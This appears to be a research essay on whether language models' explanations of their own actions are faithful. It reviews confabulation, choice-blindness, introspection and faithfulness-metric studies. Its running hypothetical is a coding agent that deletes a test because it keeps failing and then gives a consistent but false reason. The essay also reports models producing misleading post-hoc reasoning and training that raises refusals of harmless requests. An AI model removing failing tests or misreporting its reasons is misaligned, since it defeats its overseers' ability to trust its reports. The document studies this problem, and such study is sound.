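People also give reasons that seem to have played no part in their choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause them, much as an outsider would. Steps 1 to 4 of Sarkar's argument are compatible with models doing the same.

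Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, an effect called *choice blindness*.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated this with 50 people who compared pairs of chatbot answers. On four of the 20 trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They objected to only 9.0% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped answer, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, as "specific and accurate". But some people who didn't report a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had apparently kept some trace of it. Others may have noticed a swap and said nothing.

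Wu then tested 15 models on 200 pairs each. A model chose an answer and explained why, then the user replied calmly as if it had chosen the other one. In a second version, the model's first reply contained only its choice. In a third, the user correctly stated the model's choice but pressed it to reconsider.

| Who was tested | What they could see of their first reply | What happened next | Result |
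|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people | Nothing | The page showed the rejected answer as theirs | They didn't object to 91% of swaps |
| 15 models | Choice and reasons | The user named the wrong choice | Nine models accepted it at most 1.5% of the time, the other six 4.1% to 33.0% |
| 15 models | Choice only | The user named the wrong choice | Acceptance rose in four models and fell in one, while six still almost always objected |
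| 13 models | Choice and reasons | The user named the right choice but urged the other | The median model gave in 91.4% of the time |

DeepSeek-R1 had the largest rise, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that models detect the error by matching text rather than by monitoring themselves. Models can find out what they chose by rereading, which the people couldn't do, but rereading would reveal the reason only if the model had written it down. The models that gave in under pressure weren't blind to their choices, because the user had just stated them correctly.

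### Hidden causes and changed choices

The stockings' position may have made the rightmost pair look better, in which case the shoppers could have been right about their own reasons. *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* (Sandis, 2015) develops this into a general defence of people's explanations. In one example, Professor Moody thinks he grades purely on merit, but his moods affect his grading. When he is in a bad mood, a reference in an essay strikes him as pedestrian, though he might otherwise have found it imaginative. He still marks the essay down because he finds the reference pedestrian, and the hidden cause, his mood, doesn't compete with that reason because it explains why the reference struck him that way.

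Sandis thinks psychologists have confused explanatory reasons with motivating ones. We can say that the reason for a cow's death was BSE, but not that BSE was the cow's reason for dying.

Sandis proposes a test for whether a stated reason affected a choice. If attractive packaging sells a detergent only by making people think it's better, that belief affects the choice. If people would have bought the detergent whatever they thought of its quality, their stated reason had no effect. Sandis says the evidence supports the first description, but the stockings experiment doesn't establish this. Nisbett and Wilson later suggested that people simply favour whichever item they see last. A shopper could have settled on the last pair and only then looked for something good about it. To decide between these accounts, the researchers would have had to find out what shoppers thought of the stockings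 before they chose.

Choice blindness is harder for Sandis to explain, because participants defend a choice they never made. Sandis suggests that they may have had no reason for the original choice and assumed that they must have had one. The philosopher Dominic Lopes suggests instead that once they believe they chose the second face, they come to prefer it, and their reasons fit the new preference. When Johansson's team later asked people to choose again, they tended to pick the face they had defended. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) misled people about their political opinions and found that the resulting shifts in opinion were still present a week later. The shifts were larger in people who had given reasons for the opinions they were told they held.

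On this account, the participants know what they prefer now but are wrong to think they preferred it all along. That helps defend their self-knowledge, but it wouldn't help the programmer, who wants to know why the agent did what it did earlier.

A model's assessment of an option can also change once it has a record of choosing that option. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it revise its answer. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when the researchers hid that choice. Similarly, the coding agent may view the deletion more favourably once the delete command is in its context. Its reply could then express its present view accurately but still give the wrong motive for the deletion.

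### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

A model may also choose an action before it writes the reason, even when the reason appears first. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always listed first. The models picked up this pattern and wrote convincing but misleading reasoning for the resulting answers. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered models' chains of thought, for example by inserting mistakes, and found that larger models sometimes ignored the written reasoning when answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes other tests in which models used hints planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

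These experiments compared what models wrote with what they answered. The researchers behind *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* looked at the activations just before the reasoning began. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions and averaged the activations separately for runs that ended in "yes" and in "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction,

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}},$$

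and the more closely the activations for a new question point that way, the more likely the model is to answer "yes". The researchers measured success by how often a random "yes" case scored higher than a random "no" case, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores were at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and for judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally helped the models most.

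The researchers then pushed the activations along this direction while a model was reasoning. One model that had previously answered a sports question correctly wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and gave the answer that this implied. In other cases, models stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* describes similar fabrications in three model families, though post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics.

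Reasoning that a model writes after settling on an answer can still be correct. A model may already represent Messi as a footballer, settle on its answer because of that, and then write both down. In that case, the reason existed before the decision even though the model wrote it down afterwards. The steering experiment shows that a model can invent a premise to suit an answer, but not how often it does so without steering.

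Misleading written reasoning can still override an answer the model had already settled on. It changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. The models didn't need to reason in writing to answer these questions. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 20% of answers changed for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

For harder problems, the answer often doesn't exist until the model has worked through them. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) interrupted small Qwen 2.5 models at each step of a mathematical word problem and asked for the answer. The models were rarely right early on and became more accurate as they worked. In the grid world described earlier, the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. A coding agent that has to compare two long test files may therefore need to write out the comparison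 to reach a decision, but if it can recognise a duplicate immediately, it may write the comparison after deciding.

### Reports that change with the wording

Models' reports about their current state can change even when their situation doesn't. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 a task that was impossible because the software rejected everything they submitted. The models had to rate their distress from 1 to 7 with every action. They could also use a tool that was described as resetting their "internal processing state to baseline" but had no effect on the task.

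After the models used the tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect in every model. Most of the fall came from the tool's description, since pairing that description with a neutral response produced a similar drop of 1.29 points. The effect persisted in two of the four models even when they were told to ignore such language and rate only their progress.

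Szeider points out that the ratings might still be faithful, because the description could have changed an internal state that the models then reported. The models were also reporting states, not reasons for acting. But the programmer's question, "Why did you delete a perfectly good test?", might similarly change the agent's assessment of the deletion before it answers.

*Don't Ask* (2026) found that asking a model to rate its internal state numerically disturbed that state. Steering the activations changed the ratings, so they depended partly on something internal. But there was no strong evidence that the models used their state from before the question, although attention would have allowed it.

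### Whether models can introspect

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) is the most direct challenge to step 6 of Sarkar's argument. Lindsey counts a model's report of an internal state as introspective only if the report is accurate and would have been different had the state been different. The model must also draw on internal information rather than read its own output, and must recognise the state before putting it into words. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this recognition.

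In one experiment, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

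In another experiment, which is closer to the programmer's question, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, where it made no sense, and the model then said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added a representation of bread to the activations from before that word, the model said it had meant to write it. The text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the earlier activations. So models can sometimes use information from before an action when they talk about it afterwards. Lindsey stresses that they usually fail, and that they add details about their experience that nobody can verify.

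Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that detecting an injected thought requires introspection. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations were unusually large, without representing them *as* its own states. To test what models detect, Singh et al. sometimes used the prompt to push a model toward a concept instead of altering its activations directly. Four open-weight models often reported this as an injection, even after being told the difference. They seem to have detected that something was unusual, but not what kind of interference caused it.

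Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. In one comparison, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time, so the model could have made its predictions without using information about its activations.

Some of this criticism matters less for stated reasons. Singh and colleagues want a model to represent its own states as states, but people usually answer "Why did you do that?" with a fact about the world. The agent's reply would be correct if duplication led it to delete the test, even if it had no concept of its own activations. But the reply is evidence of this only if it depends on what happened before the deletion, and not just on what the agent could read in its context.

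Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that models can't introspect because they lack a subject that persists through a conversation. She adds that a person who introspects can't be mistaken about *whose* state it is, whereas a model relies on text that would support the same judgement about another system. This fits an agent that reads its log, since the log would look the same if another agent had issued the delete command, but it fits the "bread" experiment less well, because the answer there depended on the model's earlier activations. The programmer also doesn't need the model to have a persisting self, only a reliable connection between what led to the deletion and the model's reply.

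There is some evidence of such connections. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed and found internal components that influenced whether a model reported an intervention and where it said the intervention was. But a state can affect behaviour without appearing in reports. The model in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) had a "pain" state that changed its behaviour, and researchers could train it to name that state without error. Without this training, their questions produced no more reports than controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. If the coding agent's run of failures worked the same way, it could lead to the deletion without appearing in the agent's explanation.

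Training has also produced accurate reports about reasons. Plunkett and colleagues (2025), whose work Singh and colleagues describe, trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a problem. The models then reported those weights accurately. Plunkett's team notes that the models may have learned a general fact about themselves instead of observing each decision. A coding agent with this kind of knowledge could correctly say that it tends to remove duplicates but still be wrong about the login test.

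A model's report may also be accurate because of what models have in common. In a study of grammar, Song and colleagues (2025) found that a model's stated judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that researchers therefore need evidence from inside the model that its behaviour and its report share a cause.

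Researchers could test whether an agent's explanation draws on its earlier activations by adapting the "bread" experiment. They would take an agent that had not deleted the login test, insert the deletion command into its session, and ask why it deleted the test. An agent that relied only on the transcript would probably offer a reason, while one that used its earlier activations might deny having meant to do it. To test the reason itself, they could plant a representation of duplication in the activations from before the command in some runs, and one of repeated failure in others. If the explanation draws on those activations, it should change with what they planted, even though the transcript stayed the same.

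## Whether consistency shows that a stated reason is correct

If the programmer compares the agent's reply with its other claims, its decisions and its handling of similar tests and finds no conflict, the reply is consistent. It is correct only if duplication was the agent's reason for deleting the login test, and a reply can have either property without the other.

### Four versions of the deletion

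In each version below, the agent tells the programmer that it removed the login test because it duplicated another one.

| | The reply conflicts with nothing | The reply conflicts with an earlier report |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The agent finds that the session test checks everything the login test does. It reports this and deletes the login test for that reason. | The agent overlooks the session test and reports that only the login test covers password expiry. Later it reads the session test, sees the duplication and deletes the login test for that reason, but never withdraws the report. |
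| **Incorrect** | The session test does check everything the login test does, but the agent deletes the login test because it keeps failing. When the programmer asks why, it looks for a reason that fits the session and finds the duplication. | The agent reports, correctly, that only the login test covers password expiry. It deletes the test because it keeps failing and then says it was a duplicate. |

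The agent that gave the consistent but incorrect reply could keep giving such replies indefinitely. Before each explanation, it would reread the transcript and pick a reason that doesn't conflict with it. When it encountered a similar test, it would look up what it said last time and act consistently with that. The programmer would never catch it in a contradiction, because it would check its reasons for consistency regardless of what led to the action. A longer memory would make it more consistent without making its reasons more correct.

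The agent with the correct but inconsistent reply missed a file and then left a false report uncorrected, but neither mistake concerns why it deleted the test. If a programmer insisted on consistency, the agent might remove the conflict by saying that it deleted the test because the test was slow, which would replace a correct reason with an incorrect one.

### What the tests compare

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that most tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency instead. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A typical test changes the question or the written reasoning and checks whether the model's answer and explanation still fit together. This compares the model's outputs without examining the process behind them. A model might use some of its parameters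 to choose an answer and quite different ones to explain it, and the two could still fit. Parcalabescu and Frank add that passing such a test is provisional, because another edit might expose a conflict.

The researchers also ran eight existing tests on the same 11 open models, and the results varied widely. On a task about how two sentences are logically related, one LLaMA 2 model scored 1% on one test and 65% on another. The older GPT-2 scored 0% on three tests of its written reasoning and 100% on two others. Its answers mostly stayed the same after the researchers' edits. A model passes the first three tests if its answer changes when someone cuts the reasoning short, adds a mistake or replaces it with dots. It passes the other two if its answer stays the same. A model that never changes its answer will therefore fail the first three and pass the other two, whatever its reasons are.

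Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each word of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. It might detect a mismatch if an agent's deletion depended on the failure log but its explanation depended on the test files. Parcalabescu and Frank still class it as a measure of consistency, though one that comes closer to the model's workings.

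Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that many of these tests assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built pairs of models that break this assumption. They gave one copy of a model the false information that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy the false information that London is. Both copies should deny that Paris is the capital, but the explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is right for the first copy and wrong for the second. Similarly, two agents might delete the same login test, one because it is a duplicate and the other because it keeps failing.

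Since they knew which explanation was right, Zaman and Srivastava could check how often a test $F$ gave it the higher score,

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[F(\text{right}_i) > F(\text{wrong}_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the right explanation scored higher and 0 otherwise. Choosing at random would give 0.5. They tried seven tests, CC-SHAP among them, on two models and four tasks. None was significantly better than chance throughout. The most reliable test, which paraphrases the reasoning, scored above 0.5 in all eight comparisons, but the difference was significant in only five. On simple factual questions, replacing the reasoning with dots picked out the right explanation 82.4% of the time for a Qwen model but only 28.0% of the time for a Gemma model.

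Some of these results make the tests look worse than they are. Two tests, including one based on simulatability, scored close to zero, but their ratings are coarse and the formula counts ties as failures. On the analogy task, the researchers' edits also failed more than half the time, so the explanation treated as correct was often wrong. On the factual questions, the edits nearly always worked, but the tests were still unreliable.

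### Prediction, rationale and explanation

A similar problem arises when researchers use language models to account for *human* decisions. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three things a model might do: *predict* what people choose, provide a *rationale* that plausibly accounts for the choice, or *explain* the choice, which requires an account that tracks whatever produced or shaped it.

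A model can predict people's behavior and give a plausible reason for it without that reason being correct. Suppose a model predicts how people will bet and says they are avoiding losses. It may have learned the betting patterns from correlations and the explanation from psychology textbooks, while the people were simply comparing average payoffs. Wang calls for evidence that a model merely repeating learned explanations would fail to produce. For loss avoidance, researchers could change what counts as a loss and see whether people's bets change as the explanation implies.

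Wang says that being faithful to the model's own computation differs from explaining a human decision, so the ladder doesn't fully apply to the coding agent. Some of the evidence Wang recommends, such as eye movements, has no obvious counterpart in a model, but experimenters can rerun a model and alter its activations, which they can't do with a person. The agent is also explaining its own action, so information about the decision could reach its explanation from inside, which can't happen when a model explains a stranger's bet.

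The distinction between the three achievements does apply here, and so does the requirement to rule out a narrator. An agent that explains a deletion afterwards can see the outcome it is explaining, as Wang's narrator can. If its explanation fits what it does with similar tests, that is evidence that the explanation helps predict its behavior. Mayne and colleagues tested a narrator by replacing the models' own explanations with ones from other models. The models' own explanations did slightly better, and only that small part of the gain could count as evidence of explanation in Wang's sense.

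Wang also suggests swapping the outcome and checking whether the account changes to fit the new outcome. The models in the secret-choice experiment would do badly on this test, since they gave reasons for whichever option a random draw had picked.

### Keeping to a stated reason

The discussion so far has assumed that a correct reason reports something already present in the agent. McGeer's view that stated reasons are partly commitments suggests an objection. An agent that says "I remove duplicated tests" can make that true by removing them. If it also leaves other tests alone and corrects any departures from this policy, there may be no further fact about the policy to find in its activations. Consistency would then be part of what makes the statement correct.

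This is convincing for statements of policy, but acting on a reason later can't make it the reason for an earlier deletion. Still, people often ask about a single action to learn the policy behind it, so it matters whether a model can be made to act consistently with what it says about itself.

Developers usually score a model's outputs one at a time, and Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this leaves models free to be inconsistent. They propose training models for consistency across outputs, including consistency with their own descriptions of their behaviour. Some of the same researchers then built a method for doing this, which Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, describe. It has four steps:

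1. Ask the model a general question about itself, such as how it handles requests that involve discrimination, and record its description.
2. Separately, give it a particular request of that kind and record what it does. The model sees neither output while it writes the other.
3. Score how well the description and the behaviour agree.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make outputs with high scores more likely.

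If $d$ is the description, $b$ the behaviour and $\phi$ the agreement score, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(d, b)\big],$$

which is the same as raising the average agreement. The score can rise in two ways. *Explanation training* rewards descriptions that match the existing behaviour, and *behaviour training* rewards behaviour that matches the existing descriptions. The researchers can also mix the two,

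$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}},$$

so that $\lambda = 0$ trains only the descriptions and $\lambda = 1$ only the behaviour. The first treats a description like the detective's list, and the second treats it like the shopper's.

### Describing coins

The researchers first tried explanation training where they knew the right answer. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to write out flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 50 of the coins they also taught it to state that probability. For another 40 they used Self-CTRL, which scored a stated probability $p$ by how well it predicted the model's own flips. If the model had written $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the score was

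$$\phi = \frac{h\log p + t\log(1-p)}{h+t}.$$

With 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 0.7 scores about −0.61 and stating 0.5 scores about −0.69, so the accurate statement earns more.

The model was not trained to describe the last ten coins. On these, the match between what it stated and how it flipped rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than stating the average every time. The R² between its statements and the coins' true probabilities was 0.63, only slightly below the 0.69 of a model that had learned the right answers for all the other 90 coins.

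A coin's name gives no clue to its probability, so the model presumably drew on whatever it had learned by imitating that coin's flips. This is some evidence that the statement and the behaviour have a common source, but only because the experiment left the model no other obvious way to get the answer. Agreement alone would not have supported that conclusion. A stated probability is also not a reason. The model had no reason for making any particular flip heads, and it was not asked for one.

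### Describing refusals

In the second experiment, the model described in two or three sentences which requests of a given kind it would refuse. No formula can score such a rule, so the researchers used a jury of eight copies of the model, each of which judged whether a response complied with the rule. They told each copy to favour or reject a different ethical theory.

To test the rules, another model, Gemini, acted as an auditor, reading each rule and writing new requests that the model should refuse or answer if the rule was correct. Before training, the model refused only 36% of the requests it should have refused according to its own rules. After explanation training, it refused 92% of them and still answered 99% of those it should have answered. After mixed training, it refused 91% of the requests it should have refused.

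Behaviour training cut the model's failure rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%. It also raised the model's refusal rate on a sample of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Pres and colleagues call this a small shift, but it may matter to users whose harmless requests are refused.

It is less clear that behaviour training taught the model to follow its stated rules. The auditor's refusal predictions were right 62% of the time, well below the result for explanation training. On 400 borderline requests, the rules made predictions worse. The reported gain of −0.29 implies that accuracy was about 72% with the rule and 78.5% without it. The researchers suggest that the original rules were vague, so training the model to satisfy them made it more cautious in general, which an observer could predict without reading any rule.

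They also trained a comparison model using a judge that never saw a stated rule and assessed only whether the model would endorse the response. This model did slightly better on the auditor's test. The behaviour-trained model scored higher with the jury, 0.77 to 0.61, but it had been trained on the jury's score. If the stated rules had been guiding the model's conduct, they would probably have made more difference.

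### Rules that agree too easily

A model could have high agreement without saying anything useful. A model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. A model could also adopt a rule that fits any behaviour. In early runs, models drifted towards reporting that they followed the principle "be safe" whatever the request. The coding agent could do the same by saying that it removes tests "when they are no longer needed". No deletion would conflict with that rule, so the programmer would learn nothing from it.

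Pres and colleagues took several precautions. They asked for concrete criteria about one kind of request at a time, so that one slogan couldn't cover every kind. They used jurors with conflicting ethical views, who should disagree more about a vague rule than a precise one. Jurors also had to reject any rule that was irrelevant to the request. During behaviour training, a separate judge penalised refusals that the rule didn't call for.

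These measures worked better against vague rules than against narrow ones. In one example, a user asks the model to search university applications for minority candidates who might struggle with the programme's "traditional values". The untrained model has a rule against promoting discrimination but offers to help, and no juror finds this consistent. After explanation training, the model still complies, but all eight jurors find it consistent. Its rule for hate speech now mentions instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures. The model became consistent by dropping discrimination from its description, and the jurors accepted the new rule when they should have rejected it as irrelevant.

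A narrow rule may also have made the auditor's test easier. If a rule has the model refuse only extreme requests, Gemini will tend to write extreme requests for it to refuse, even though Gemini was told to stay near the boundary. One such request asked how to engineer a deadly virus. The 400 borderline requests are better evidence because Gemini wrote them without seeing the rules. On those, the trained rules raised predictive accuracy from about 73% to about 95%. Part of that gain may come from the auditor learning that the model answers nearly everything, which is still useful information.

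The method needs behaviour that includes cases on both sides of a rule. When the researchers tried it on Qwen3-8B, which complied with almost everything they asked during training, a vague rule and a specific one fitted its behaviour equally well. Its agreement scores were high from the start, but its rules still predicted its refusals poorly. Similarly, if every test the coding agent sees is both duplicated and failing, it can give either reason without being inconsistent.

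### What an inconsistency proves

If two of the agent's statements are incompatible, at least one of them is false, but it needn't be the stated reason.

A mismatch between a stated reason and later behaviour is harder to interpret, because it does not always mean that the model reasoned in some other way. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) write in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* that it must mean this, but their own results show why that does not follow. In one earlier test, researchers inserted a mistake into a model's reasoning and expected its answer to change. For a question about wearing sandals in snow, they changed the step "snow is cold and slippery" to say that snow is warm and sticky. They left the next step, that sandals in snow leave your feet cold and wet, unchanged, so the model had little cause to change its answer.

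Le and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate such edits from 0 to 3 by how far they should shift support from one answer to another. Its ratings agreed well with a person's. In every dataset they examined, more than half the edits scored 0 or 1. A model was right to keep its answer after one of these low-scoring edits, but the original test would have counted this against its explanation.

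A correct reason can also fail a consistency check. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model's answer can change because someone removed a comma or simply ran the model again. If the agent deletes the login test in one run and keeps it in the next, the difference may be unrelated to duplication. However, chance accounted for only a minority of the failures that Mayne and colleagues found in the Qwen 3 models.

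An action can also have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the programmer adds a check to the login test that no other test makes, so that it is no longer a duplicate, and the agent still deletes it when rerun. Duplication wasn't necessary for the deletion, but it might still have been a reason the first time, if the agent would have deleted the test either for being a duplicate or for failing. The rerun does refute the claim that duplication was the only reason, provided that the agent noticed the new check and would do the same again.

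### When consistency is evidence

How much a passed test should raise the programmer's confidence depends on how often incorrect reasons pass it. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{incorrect}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{incorrect})} \times \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})}.$$

Suppose the programmer initially gives the reply a 50% chance of being correct, and correct replies pass 95% of the time. A pass raises that probability to only 51% if incorrect replies pass 90% of the time, but to 83% if they pass 20% of the time.

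Some evidence suggests that faithful explanations usually pass tests of a model's outputs. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, compared such tests with one that intervenes on the model. The intervention test adjusts the model's parameters to weaken the knowledge behind a reasoning step, then checks whether the answer changes. Explanations that passed it also passed the output tests about 95% of the time. But passing the intervention test doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful, and Sun and colleagues stress that nobody has a definitive measure of faithfulness. The 95% figure also doesn't measure how often unfaithful explanations pass the output tests. Zaman and Srivastava's pairs suggest that they pass several common tests nearly as often as faithful ones do.

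The programmer can make it harder for an incorrect reason to pass. One way is to check the agent's behavior in a new session without its explanation, because an agent that can reread its explanation can act to match it. Another is to choose cases where the likely reasons would lead to different actions, such as a duplicate test that passes and a failing test that duplicates nothing. The reason must also be specific enough to rule something out, like "it was a duplicate" rather than "it was no longer needed".

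If developers reward a model for agreeing with itself, it may learn to pass consistency tests without becoming more faithful. To check for this, Sun and colleagues trained three models to do better on output tests and then applied the parameter test. Scores on the parameter test improved in 40 of 48 cases, so the models had learned more than how to pass the tests they trained on. Depending on the output test and the dataset, the improvement ranged from about 21% to about 83% of what training on the parameter test itself achieved. Training on one output test often failed to improve scores on the others, so a gain on a single test is weak evidence of a broader improvement.

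Even a demanding test mostly shows what an agent tends to do. Suppose that in new sessions, without seeing its earlier reply, the agent reliably removes duplicate tests that pass and keeps unique tests that fail. The programmer then has good evidence that it tends to delete tests because they are duplicates, not because they fail. This makes it more likely that the agent deleted the login test for the reason it gave, provided that nothing unusual happened in the original session. But an agent that usually removes duplicates can still delete one test because it kept failing. If that test was also a duplicate, the agent's later behaviour may never show which reason it acted on.
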